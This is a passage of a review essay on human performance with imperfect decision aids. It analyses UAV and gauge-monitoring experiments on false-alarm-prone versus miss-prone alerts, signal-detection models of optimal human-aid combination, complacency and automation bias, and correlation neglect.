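Pilots did no worse at their most important task. The alarms had little effect on how accurately pilots flew or how well they reported on command targets, and pilots did not ask for their instructions to be repeated any more often. Pilots did worse at monitoring the gauges and, less certainly, at searching for hidden targets. Whether an imperfect alarm made the mission worse overall therefore depends on how serious an unreported system failure is.

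### How workload changed the result

The perfect alarm helped pilots more when they were busy, as designers usually expect of an aid. It saved them 5.0 seconds per failure at quiet moments and 6.6 at busy ones. It raised detection only at busy moments, because unaided pilots already caught every failure at quiet ones. Unreliable alarms also saved time at quiet moments, when pilots could easily have managed without them, but slowed pilots down at busy moments, when they most needed help.

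The average effect on response time therefore depends on how many failures come at busy moments. A calculation from the times in the table shows how much. The false-alarm-prone alarm saved 4.2 seconds at quiet moments and cost 11.8 at busy ones. If h is the share of failures that come at busy moments, the savings and costs balance when

4.2 × (1 − h) = 11.8 × h

which gives h = 4.2 / 16.0, or about 26%. If more than about a quarter of failures come at busy moments, pilots with this alarm respond more slowly on average than pilots without one. The miss-prone alarm saved 3.8 seconds and cost 3.3, so the balance comes at about 54%.

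Unaided pilots caught every failure at quiet moments, so the alarms could not improve detection then to offset the losses at busy moments. If any failures come at busy moments, average detection with the imperfect alarms is therefore below the unaided baseline. If half came at busy moments, unaided pilots would detect 96% of all failures, those with the false-alarm-prone alarm 71% and those with the miss-prone alarm 79%. This supports claim (b), that people do worse on average with the aid, for a mission with this mixture of easy and demanding periods. In a mission where the pilot was rarely busy, the alarms would reduce detection very little and improve speed.

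An experiment that tested the alarms only at quiet moments would have found that all of them helped. Laboratory tests that give people one task at a time can therefore overstate the value of an unreliable aid, particularly one meant for people doing several things at once.

### Where the pilots looked

The eye tracker recorded how pilots divided their gaze at quiet moments, when reliance should matter most. The researchers also used it to measure compliance, as the time pilots took to look at the gauges after an alarm at busy moments. For unaided pilots, they measured this time from the failure.

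| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm-prone alarm | Miss-prone alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the camera view, quiet moments | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Gaze on the map, quiet moments | 36.7% | 39.2% | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Gaze on the gauges, quiet moments | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Gaze on the message box, quiet moments | 4.1% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Delay before the first look at the gauges, busy moments | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

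The delays fit Meyer's prediction about compliance very well. Pilots whose alarm was prone to misses heard few false alarms, and they looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with the perfect alarm. Pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look, almost as long as unaided pilots took to notice a failure.

Where the pilots looked fits the prediction about reliance. The perfect alarm more than halved the time pilots spent looking at the gauges and let them look more at the ground. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent more time on the gauges than unaided pilots did, but the extra checking did not improve their detection of failures. Unaided pilots already caught every failure at quiet moments, and at busy moments the pilots with the miss-prone alarm did worse than the unaided pilots.

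However, pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms looked at the gauges about as much as unaided pilots did, although the alarm missed only one failure in ten and they could have left the gauges alone for most of the flight. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made pilots distrust the alarm in general, which would mean that false alarms weaken reliance too.

Compliance and reliance explain the difference between the two imperfect alarms better than they explain why pilots did worse with either alarm than with none. At busy moments, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm looked at the gauges slightly sooner than unaided pilots, yet they reported 42% of failures, while unaided pilots reported 92%. Lost compliance can explain the slow first look, but not why these pilots reported fewer failures than pilots who had no alarm to comply with. The 58% reported by pilots with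 the miss-prone alarm is also unexpectedly low, because under Meyer's distinction misses should mainly harm performance on other tasks.

Wickens and colleagues estimate that pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm spent an additional 7.5 seconds examining the gauges before responding. Their responses came about 19 seconds later than with the perfect alarm, but their first looks came only 11.5 seconds later, and the researchers attribute the difference to checking. The estimate is doubtful because unaided pilots' average response came 11.5 seconds after a failure and their average first look came at 19 seconds, though a pilot can hardly report a failure before looking at the gauge. The two averages must cover different sets of failures, so the difference between them does not reliably measure the time between a look and a response. The researchers also do not say how they handled failures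 that a pilot never reported when they calculated the average response time.

The gaze percentages should add up to at most 100% in each group, but they add up to about 104% for the unaided pilots and between 109% and 111% for the others. Rescaling each group's percentages to total 100% reduces the share of gaze on the gauges from 18.6% to about 17% for the miss-prone group and from 13.0% to about 12.5% for the unaided group. The order of the groups stays the same for both the gauges and the camera view, so the broad pattern holds, but the exact differences deserve little weight.

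### The strength of the evidence

The groups were small, and probably smaller than the total of 39 pilots suggests. For the performance scores, Wickens and colleagues report 26 error degrees of freedom. In a comparison of four groups, that number is four less than the number of people analysed, which implies 30 pilots, or seven or eight in each group. Wickens and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other nine.

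With groups this small, one pilot who went from detecting every failure at busy moments to detecting none would change the group's average by 12 to 14 percentage points. The false-alarm-prone group's detection rate was 50 points below the baseline, a difference that would take at least four such pilots to produce. The 34-point loss with the miss-prone alarm would take at least three. But a single pilot could cause most of the 16-point gap between the two imperfect alarms. Each pilot also met only ten failures, some of them at quiet moments, so each pilot's score for busy moments is based on only a few failures.

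The alarms' effects on detection and response time both differed between quiet and busy moments. If workload made no difference, differences this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so this is good evidence that workload mattered. But the researchers do not report separate tests of each imperfect alarm against no alarm at busy moments. The claim that both did worse than no alarm therefore rests on this broader result and the size of the gaps. The evidence is weakest for the miss-prone alarm's effect on response time, where the gap was only 3.3 seconds.

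Several of the finer comparisons are marginal. The paper reports a p-value of 0.04 for the gap in detection between the two imperfect alarms. That matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction; a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The difference between these alarms in gaze on the camera view has a p-value of 0.06, which Wickens and colleagues call significant although the usual threshold is 0.05. The evidence for a gap in response time is much stronger, with a p-value below 0.01. The data therefore support the view that false alarms slowed pilots more than misses did, but provide weaker evidence that false alarms caused more missed failures.

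The hidden targets provide the weakest evidence. Differences in detection as large as those between the four groups would arise about one time in ten if the alarms had no effect, and the differences in speed were not statistically significant. Pilots with the perfect alarm also found fewer hidden targets than unaided pilots, 82% against 89%, although they spent more time looking at the camera view. Meyer's distinction does not predict this. Either the extra time did not help pilots find targets, or the seven-point difference arose by chance. The miss-prone group found 61%, a much larger drop and in the predicted direction, but the evidence that misses harmed the search is only suggestive.

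## Are false alarms or missed warnings more harmful?

Two equally accurate aids can harm performance by different amounts. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms did more harm than misses. But Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found that pilots did better with an alert that gave more false alarms and missed fewer conflicts between aircraft.

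When designers set an alarm's threshold, they have to choose whether its errors will be mostly misses or mostly false alarms. According to Wickens and Colcombe, they usually set the threshold low because they assume a miss is more harmful than a false alarm.

### Two aids that were each right on 48 of 80 trials

Dixon and colleagues gave each student with an imperfect alert 32 errors, all of one kind, far more than the pilots in the UAV experiments had encountered. Each trial lasted 30 seconds. A bar around the rim of the gauge showed thousands and a needle showed hundreds. Students had to add the two and check whether the sum was within a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, which changed on every trial. Any failure began between the fifth and twelfth seconds, and the reading then stayed out of range until the student reported it or the trial ended.

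The researchers told students in advance which kind of error their alert would make, asked them to give the gauge and the tracking task equal priority, and paid bonuses for performance. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student's response had been correct.

The counts show how much an alarm and a silence were worth from each aid:

| | False-alarm-prone alert | Miss-prone alert |
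|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were true | 40 of 72 (56%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Silences that were true | 8 of 8 (100%) | 40 of 72 (56%) |

Half of all trials contained a failure. When the false-alarm-prone alert sounded, the chance of a failure rose only from 50% to 56%, and when the miss-prone alert stayed silent, it fell only to 44%. On 72 of 80 trials, therefore, each aid gave almost no information about whether there was a failure. On the other eight, silence from the false-alarm-prone alert meant there was no failure, and a sound from the miss-prone alert meant there was one.

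If anything, the false-alarm-prone alert should have been more useful, because it also showed when a failure might have begun. It never missed a failure, so the gauge was certainly in range whenever the alert was silent. A student could have tracked the ball until the alert sounded and then read the gauge once. Students with the miss-prone alert had to keep watching the gauge, much as unaided students did.

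### The errors that students made

| | No aid | Perfect alert | False-alarm-prone alert | Miss-prone alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Agreement with true alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with true silences | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement with false alarms | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreement with misses | – | – | – | 5% |

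As with sensitivity, only students with the false-alarm-prone alert had reliably worse response times than students with no aid. The misses may still have done moderate harm that groups this small couldn't reveal. Dixon and colleagues had also dropped one student from the miss-prone group for unusually poor tracking.

Calculated from the agreement rates, the average student with the false-alarm-prone alert overlooked about three of the 40 failures and reported about 12 that had not happened, which makes 82% of trials correct. With the miss-prone alert, the average student overlooked fewer than two and reported about seven that had not happened, which makes 89% correct. An unaided d′ of 3.03 corresponds to about 93% correct, if unaided students made both kinds of error equally often.

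The students whose alert never missed a failure overlooked slightly more failures than those whose alert missed four out of five. The difference was only about one failure per student, and the researchers did not test it. Still, lowering the alert's threshold to prevent missed failures would not have helped in this task.

The same rates are relevant to claim (a), that people do worse on the cases the aid gets wrong. When the alert sounded falsely, students were right only 65% of the time, far below what they would probably have managed alone. When the miss-prone alert missed a failure, students caught it 95% of the time, about as often as they would have unaided. So wrong advice reduced accuracy only when it was a false alarm. But vigilance also led the students with the miss-prone alert to report more failures that hadn't happened, on 18% of the uneventful trials compared with 7% for students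 with the perfect alert.

Students with the miss-prone alert responded in 0.37 seconds on the eight trials with an alarm, as fast as students with the perfect alert. If the overall average of 0.88 seconds weights all failures equally, they took about 1.0 second on the failures the alert missed, slightly slower than unaided students. A miss-prone alert that sounded more often might therefore have saved time overall.

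Other experiments also suggest that people guard more closely against misses. Schuler describes one by Gérard and Manzey, in which participants changed their behaviour strongly in response to small differences in how often silence was correct, but much less in response to differences in how often alarms were true. In Schuler's own pooled analysis, the rate at which people checked the raw data rose more steeply as silences became less trustworthy (a slope of 0.90) than as alarms did (0.52), though the difference between the slopes was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

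### Tracking suffered before the alert sounded

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that false alarms should not reduce reliance. To test this, Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only from the start of each trial to the first failure or false alarm. If the distinction held, students with the false-alarm-prone alert should have tracked as well as those with the perfect alert during this period.

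Students with the false-alarm-prone alert tracked much worse, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group. The text of the results gives 98 for unaided students and 131 for those with the perfect alert, but these two figures are probably swapped, because the same sentence describes the perfect alert as a possible improvement and a lower error is better. Either way, 243 is at least 85% above the unaided figure. Schuler, summarising the researchers' 2007 article, also reports that students with the false-alarm-prone alert tracked worse than those without an aid.

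Tracking performance did not differ significantly between the two imperfect alerts. The evidence therefore suggests that false alarms hurt the concurrent task about as much as misses, which is more than Meyer's distinction predicts, but it does not establish that false alarms hurt it more than misses did.

### Why false alarms might also weaken reliance

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which could all be true. The first is that the alert sounds disrupted tracking. The false-alarm-prone alert sounded 72 times, against 40 for the perfect alert and eight for the miss-prone one, and sudden sounds draw attention. But the researchers measured tracking before the alert sounded in each trial, and at least 18 seconds after any alert in the previous one. A direct interruption can't have lasted that long, so the sounds would have to affect tracking indirectly, for instance by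 keeping students tense. The researchers suggest testing this by equalising the number of sounds across groups.

Another possibility is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and damage trust in the aid as a whole. People usually recognise a false alarm as soon as they check it, and they find it annoying, but they may discover a miss much later or never. Someone who comes to think of the aid as unreliable may also stop trusting it when it gives no alarm. In this experiment, though, students knew which error to expect, and the red or green flash gave them feedback on misses too. If they did distrust the aid in general, they did so despite having good information about what it could and could not do.

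Finally, students may have looked at the gauge early so that they could judge an alarm faster. Dixon and colleagues doubt that this worked, because these students took longer to respond than any other group. They suggest that students double-checked the gauge after the alarm. Still, looking early would have been sensible, because there was an alarm in nine trials out of ten, the alarm was barely better than a coin toss, and the gauge took effort to read. If students did this, they neglected the ball because they expected to have to judge the gauge soon, and they may not have distrusted the silence at all.

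In the eye-tracking study, pilots kept checking the gauges while the false-alarm-prone alarm was silent, even though it sounded only about 12 times in nine legs of flight, too seldom to make previewing worthwhile. This favours the general distrust that Wickens and colleagues proposed over previewing as the explanation. Previewing may still have contributed in the gauge experiment, where alarms came about twice a minute.

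General distrust can't be the whole explanation either, because misses did not make students less responsive to alarms. Students with the miss-prone alert responded to its alarms at once and agreed with every one, with good reason, since the researchers had told them that its errors would be misses. Dixon and colleagues conclude that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent, but add that they can't tell from their data whether the two come from separate mental processes or from one. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, later tested directly whether the two responses are independent. Schuler counts it among the studies in which false alarms affected more than compliance.

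### Cockpit alerts that worked better with more false alarms

Wickens and Colcombe studied a display that shows pilots the other aircraft around them. Student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, a stand-in for flying. Meanwhile, a small traffic display in the corner of the screen showed slowly moving aircraft at their own altitude. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilot had to click on it if it was going to pass within three miles. An imperfect alert warned of these conflicts with a voice or a coloured border. The researchers asked pilots to give the joystick task slightly more weight than the traffic task.

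Twelve pilots used an alert that made ten misses and ten false alarms for every 80 aircraft. Twelve others used one with a lower threshold, which made four misses and 16 false alarms. Both alerts were right about 75% of the time and had similar sensitivity, with a d′ of about 1.3 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

Pilots whose alert gave more false alarms were far better at detecting conflicts, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89 for pilots with the balanced alert. If the pilots in each group made both kinds of error at the same rate, they judged about 95% and 83% of aircraft correctly, respectively. The pilots with more false alarms also had lower tracking error, at 245 against 274, as Meyer's distinction predicts for an alert that rarely misses anything.

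The gain in tracking is less certain than the gain in detection. Wickens and Colcombe report it at p = 0.05, but they use two degrees of freedom for a comparison of two groups, which should have one. With one degree of freedom, the same test statistic gives a p-value of about 0.09. The difference in detection is large enough that this correction doesn't matter. The comparison is between two separate experiments, so it depends on the two sets of pilots being alike. The researchers found no difference between them in experience or background.

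The researchers could not fully explain the improvement. The lower-threshold alert was slightly more sensitive, but not by enough to explain a gain this large. They suggested that false alarms made pilots slower to turn to the traffic display, and that the aircraft's paths were easier to judge by then. This can be at most part of the explanation, because response times did not differ reliably between the two groups overall. The lower threshold slowed pilots by about a second only when the joystick task was easy.

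The pilots' dependence on the alert also changed in a way that Meyer's distinction does not predict. With a simple on-off alert, pilots who had more false alarms were both more compliant and more reliant: they responded more readily to true alarms and took longer to notice conflicts that the alert missed. In the gauge experiment, false alarms had reduced both compliance and reliance. Because the two changed together in each experiment, the results are easier to reconcile with one general level of trust than with two separate ones.

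Wickens and Colcombe call their balanced alert "miss-prone", but it made as many false alarms as misses. Their result therefore shows that pilots did much better when the designer moved the threshold from a neutral setting towards false alarms, but not how they would have done with an alert that made only misses. The experiment also had no unaided group, so it can't show whether pilots with the balanced alert would have done better with no alert.

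### A search task that people found very hard

In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) moved the UAV simulator's imperfect aid from the gauges to the search for military targets. Finding targets was very difficult, unlike reading the gauges. The researchers varied the aid's threshold and how much priority participants gave to the search.

An aid with a reliability of only 0.6 still improved performance, but in the gauge experiment an aid with the same nominal reliability did harm or made no reliable difference. A likely reason is that people find few such targets on their own, which lowers the reliability an aid needs to break even.

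The aid's threshold still mattered. When participants directed their attention to a false-alarm-prone aid, the person and aid together performed worse. This is odd, because paying more attention to a task normally improves performance. A false alarm about a camouflaged target may be hard to dismiss even after a careful look, so extra attention might lead people to spend longer on targets that are not there. What participants prioritized had larger effects with the miss-prone aid, perhaps because people then have to find most of the targets themselves.

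Dixon and colleagues describe a closely related experiment from 2005, in which participants had an imperfect aid for the search and a perfect alarm for the gauges. False alarms disrupted the concurrent task at least as much as misses did. A poor aid can thus be worth having when a task is hard, even though its false alarms still disrupt other work.

### What could explain the disagreement

The gauge and traffic experiments addressed different questions about the threshold, as the counts for their four aids show. The figures for the traffic alerts are for the on-off version.

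| | Gauge, false-alarm-prone | Gauge, miss-prone | Traffic, more false alarms | Traffic, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms in 80 cases | 72 | 8 | 58 | 46 |
| Alarms that were true | 56% | 100% | 72% | 78% |
| Silences that were true | 100% | 56% | 82% | 71% |
| d′ of the people using it | 2.04 | 2.61 | 3.38 | 1.89 |

Dixon and colleagues compared two extremes, in which one alert sounded nine times as often as the other. In the traffic experiment, the lower threshold added only about a quarter more alarms, and the share of alarms that were true fell by about six percentage points. Pilots gave up little by accepting the extra false alarms and could rely more on the absence of an alarm. It is quite possible that both results are right, and that a small shift in the threshold towards false alarms helps while an extreme one does harm. No experiment described here tested a full range of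 settings on one task, which would be needed to find the best setting.

The consequences of delay also differed. On the traffic display, a pilot who finished correcting the cursor before looking up lost little and may have gained a clearer view of the conflict. Waiting had no such benefit with the gauge, because its reading was already out of range when the failure began. False alarms should therefore do more damage when a true alarm requires immediate action than when a slow, sceptical response is good enough.

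Alarms were also easier to check on the traffic display, where a ring marked the three-mile limit around the pilot's own aircraft. The students had to do arithmetic on a moving gauge. An aid that requires 72 checks is a burden when each one is laborious. But the difficulty of checking can't explain all the evidence, since the gauges in the UAV simulator were easy to read and false alarms still did great harm there when pilots were busy. The harm probably depends on how much attention each check takes from the other task, which can be a lot even for a simple gauge.

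People also differ in which error harms their performance more. In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008), participants acted as the gunner of a simulated tank while also handling a ground robot and a communication task. An imperfect aid pointed out hostile targets with lights or vibrations. False alarms were more harmful overall for participants who rated their attention control highly on a questionnaire, while misses were more harmful for those who rated it low.

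Chen and Terrence had suspected that such differences might explain the conflicting results of earlier studies. People who switch easily between tasks may find the targets that an aid misses, and so need its prompts less, while those who switch with difficulty may depend on the prompts and perform worse when they don't come. If so, an experiment with eight or 12 people in each group could favour either kind of alert partly because of who happened to take part.

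Emergencies were more common in all of these experiments than they are in real life. Wickens and Colcombe recommend a low threshold based on their results, but warn against applying that advice to systems in which most alarms are false, as happens in some air traffic control. In their experiment, more than half of the aircraft were on course for a conflict. If only one in 20 were, the lower-threshold alert would still catch 91% of conflicts and sound for 47% of harmless aircraft, but only about 9% of its alarms would be true. The balanced alert would do little better, at about 12%. Both percentages are far lower than for the alert that harmed performance most in the gauge experiment.

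## Why can an extra source of information make people perform worse?

Someone who gave an aid the weight it deserved could never expect to do worse with it than without it. They would ignore useless advice and follow partly useful advice only when their own evidence was weaker. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use this ideal user as the benchmark in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, and in their model an aid never makes that user worse off. The losses in the icing and alarm experiments must therefore come from the way people use an aid, or from the time and attention that using it takes.

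### The best possible combination

Suppose that a person and an aid each have their own evidence about whether an event has occurred, and that their errors are unrelated. The aid reports how strong its evidence is, and the person adds the two sources together, weighting each by its sensitivity. The sensitivity of the team is then

d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

d′ is the distance between the average evidence for events and for non-events, measured in standard deviations. The formula contains squares because it weights each source's evidence by that source's d′. With this weighting, the two averages of the summed evidence are d′(person)² + d′(aid)² apart. Because the errors are independent, the sum's standard deviation is √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²). Dividing the distance by this standard deviation gives the combined d′, which is also √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²).

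Most alarms report only yes or no, which throws away some of the aid's evidence. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best that a person can do with such an aid and found that a simple formula comes close to it:

d′(team) ≈ √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)² − 0.3 × d′(person) × d′(aid))

In this example, a person has a d′ of 1.5 and an aid has a d′ of 1.0. Events and non-events are equally common, and neither the person nor the aid is biased towards yes or no. The ideal team has a d′ of √(2.25 + 1), or about 1.8. The table shows the share of cases that this team and the alternatives decide correctly.

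| Decision rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Ideal combination, with the strength of the aid's evidence | 82% |
| Best use of a yes-or-no aid | 80% |
| Person alone | 77% |
| Coin toss whenever person and aid disagree | 73% |
| Always following the aid | 69% |

To make the best use of the yes-or-no aid, a person should lower their threshold for reporting an event after an alarm and raise it after a silence. This aid is right 69% of the time, so an event is about 2.2 times as likely as a non-event after an alarm, and a non-event is about 2.2 times as likely as an event after a silence. The person should therefore follow the aid unless their own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than 2.2 to 1.

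### Too much weight and too little

Meyer and Kuchar also calculated what happens when people move the threshold by the wrong amount. If they move it too little, they lose some of the aid's benefit, and their performance falls back towards what they would achieve alone. If they move it too far, their performance approaches that of the aid alone. When the aid is less sensitive than they are, giving it too much weight can therefore make them perform worse than they would without it.

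Suppose the person in the example believes the aid is right 90% of the time, when it is really right 69% of the time. They will overrule it only when their own evidence against it is stronger than 9 to 1. On the same assumptions, their accuracy would be about 76%, just below the 77% they would achieve alone. They can overrate the aid considerably, believing it is right up to about 86% of the time, before it does harm, and even then the loss is small unless they nearly always defer to it.

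If the aid were better, with a d′ of 2.0, it would be right 84% of the time, and a person who copied it blindly would improve from 77% to 84%. Whether too much trust does harm thus depends on how good the aid is relative to the person. Meyer and Kuchar found that people can gain most from an aid about as sensitive as themselves. When one is much better than the other, combining them can add little to the better one's performance, and giving either the wrong weight can make performance much worse.

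The students in the gauge experiment were in this position because they were far more sensitive than either imperfect alert. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, even the best use of such an alert would have raised their d′ only from 3.03 to about 3.1, so using it poorly could hurt their performance much more than using it well could help.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* also fits this pattern. Certified airport screeners had an average d′ of 2.31, and novices averaged 1.32. A diagnostic aid significantly improved the novices' detection but not the screeners'. The direct test of whether novices benefited more fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), so the study supports the pattern only tentatively.

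### How people weighted an aid in the laboratory

Meyer and Kuchar calculated what would happen if people trusted an aid too much, but their calculations don't show that people do. Bartlett and McCarley measured how people combined their own judgment with an aid's in three versions of their dot task, with a total of 113 participants. The computer coloured each dot at random, with a 52% chance that the dot would be the dominant colour. Participants could take as long as they liked, and after each trial they were told whether they had been right.

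The aid had a d′ of 3, clearly better than the participants, and the instructions stated that it was right 93% of the time. It gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence in the first and third experiments, but only the colour in the second. The third experiment also awarded points for correct answers.

Participants got about 84% of the images right alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have got 93% by simply copying it. Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' sensitivity with the sensitivity that seven decision rules would have produced. A positive number in the table means the rule would have done better than the participants.

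| Decision rule | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight each source by its sensitivity (the ideal) | +1.00 |
| Give both sources equal weight | +0.92 |
| Move one's own threshold by the ideal amount after each verdict | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either person or aid favours orange | +0.46 |
| Follow whichever of the two is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Side with the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
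| Toss a coin in every disagreement | −0.27 |

The participants' sensitivity fell between those of the two least efficient rules, but they did not necessarily use either. Someone who sided with the aid in 93% of disagreements would have leaned towards its answers far more than the participants did. The data fitted well with a model in which people moved their threshold in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. They also fitted well with a model in which each participant deferred to the aid at a fixed rate, but only if those rates were spread evenly across participants, from never deferring to always deferring. Bartlett and McCarley considered the first model more plausible, though they could not tell from their data which was correct.

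The difficulty of working out the right weights is probably not to blame, since equal weights would have done almost as well as ideal ones. Participants also seem to have ignored the numbers showing how strong the aid's evidence was. Their d′ rose by 0.48 in the first experiment, which supplied the numbers, and by 0.55 in the second, which didn't. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have wanted to avoid the effort of reading and remembering the numbers, but they did not test this.

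*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) later found similar inefficiency in face matching, where the performance of people using an aid was closest to that of the least efficient models tested. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that teams of a person and an aid were also much less efficient than pairs of people, so the problem is not just that people are bad at combining two opinions.

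People also adjust too little to the quality of the aid. *Leaving money on the table* (2026) describes an experiment in which 127 participants fell furthest below ideal performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) found that performance was close to ideal when the aid was close to chance. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) offers the explanation that the best way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it, so people who give aids too little weight come close to the ideal by default.

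These results make the harm harder to explain, because people in these experiments gave the aid too little weight, which can't by itself push them below the unaided baseline. But they had only one task, no time pressure and an image in front of them on every trial. The pilots and the students who monitored gauges had to divide their attention, and an aid can change what people look at as well as how much weight they give its advice.

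### Accepting advice and withdrawing attention

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes much of the harm to how people direct their attention. It distinguishes complacency from automation bias. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than one should because it seems to be working well, and it shows up mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias can lead people to carry out a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the aid has not signaled a problem.

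Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because in both cases people give too little attention to the raw data. People may not look at the data, or they may look without properly taking in what contradicts the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

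Pilots who check less are complacent only if they check less often than the alarm's quality justifies. To show complacency, a researcher needs a standard for how often pilots should check, and a missed failure alone doesn't provide one.

The ideal formula also assumes that people's own sensitivity stays the same when they have an aid, but it can fall if they pay less attention. In the worked example, the person has a d′ of 1.5 alone and the aid has a d′ of 1. Suppose the person looks less carefully with the aid, and their own d′ drops to 0.8. Even if they combine the two sources perfectly, the team's d′ is √(0.64 + 1), or about 1.28, and its accuracy is 74%, compared with 77% for the person alone. If the person's own d′ falls below √(1.5² − 1²), or about 1.1, the team will do worse than the person would alone, however the two sources are weighted.

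Meyer and Kuchar describe an early experiment in which this may have happened. Participants listened for a faint sound while a light indicated whether the sound was likely. In most conditions, they gave the light too little weight, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did with their aid. But when the light was highly accurate, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound and rely more on the light, even though the sound was still the better evidence.

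*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the effects of wrong advice and missing advice. Participants ran a simulated process-control system and had to diagnose its faults. Those with an aid first completed several trials in which it was always correct, so that they came to depend on it. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group never had an aid.

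When the aid was correct, participants made faster and more accurate diagnoses with less workload. When it failed, all three got worse. Missing advice mainly slowed participants and reduced their accuracy modestly, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. The researchers attribute the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency.

Missing advice probably did less harm than wrong advice because people who got no advice knew they had to find the fault themselves, while those who got wrong advice had an answer and a reason to stop looking. The finding that missing advice did less harm can't be applied to alarms that miss failures, because people can't tell from an alarm's silence whether the system is working or the alarm has missed a fault.

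The experiment shows how people perform when an aid that had seemed perfect first fails. It supports claim (a), that people do worse when the aid is wrong, but it can't establish claim (b), which is about average performance over all occasions.

The attention account fits the icing results better than the UAV results. It explains why pilots with wrong icing advice stalled so often, although we can't tell from Sarter and Schroeder's stall rates whether the pilots failed to check the aircraft's behaviour or checked it and misread it. In the UAV results, pilots with the miss-prone alarm did worse than unaided pilots at busy moments, even though eye tracking showed that they checked the gauges more at quiet ones, so the problem can't simply have been that they trusted the alarm and stopped looking.

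### The time it takes to consider advice

Even people who check carefully can do worse with an aid, because checking uses time they need for the decision itself. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, illustrate this with an invented example in which the aid is better than its user. The user alone is right 60% of the time and the aid 70%. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, without being able to tell good advice from bad. When they reject the advice, they have less time left to solve the problem, and their accuracy falls to 40%. Their overall accuracy is

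0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

which is worse than the user alone and much worse than the aid alone. On the half of cases where the user accepts the advice, they gain 10 points over working alone. On the other half they lose 20, because of the time spent on advice they did not use. If rejecting advice took no time, they would get 65% right and the aid would help.

With these numbers, the user has to accept at least two-thirds of the advice to match their unaided performance, and does best by accepting all of it. A user who carefully considers each piece of advice because the aid is fallible can therefore do worse than one who always follows the aid or always ignores it.

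This conclusion assumes that the user can't tell when the aid is wrong. If they accept 70% of the correct advice and only 30% of the wrong advice, their accuracy rises to about 66%, which is better than working alone but still worse than copying the aid. Lehner and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the user is the weaker problem solver and has not yet worked on the problem. That is reasonable for an aid that solves hard problems, but less convincing for an alarm, since a pilot can see at once from an easily read gauge whether the alarm is true.

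When an alarm makes people perform worse, it more often slows their response or interferes with a concurrent task. Dixon and colleagues thought the students whose alert was prone to false alarms were double-checking the gauge. If so, their suspicion was sensible, but the checking took time. The ideal formula describes what a person could learn from the aid but doesn't include the time needed to learn it.

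### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also go wrong by treating an aid's advice as independent when it rests on evidence they already have, an error called correlation neglect. An example from Amin and colleagues shows how much independence matters. A disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an aid each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83%.

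Now suppose the aid uses the same test result as the doctor and always gives the same answer. Its flag then adds no information, and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the second flag as independent will still believe the probability is 83%.

Two models from 2026, by largely the same researchers, predict when this mistake makes people perform worse than they would alone. In both, evidence is a pool of separate clues. The person has some of the clues and the aid has some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the aid's clues that the person already has. If the aid has four clues and the person has three of them, λ is 0.75.

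In Amin and colleagues' model, a person estimates an unknown quantity and tries to keep the squared error small. The overlap, λ, is the share of the aid's information that the person already has. If λ is below one half, the aid always helps, because more than half of its information is new. If λ is above one half, the aid does harm unless its precision exceeds 2λ − 1 times the precision the person already has from their own evidence and background knowledge.

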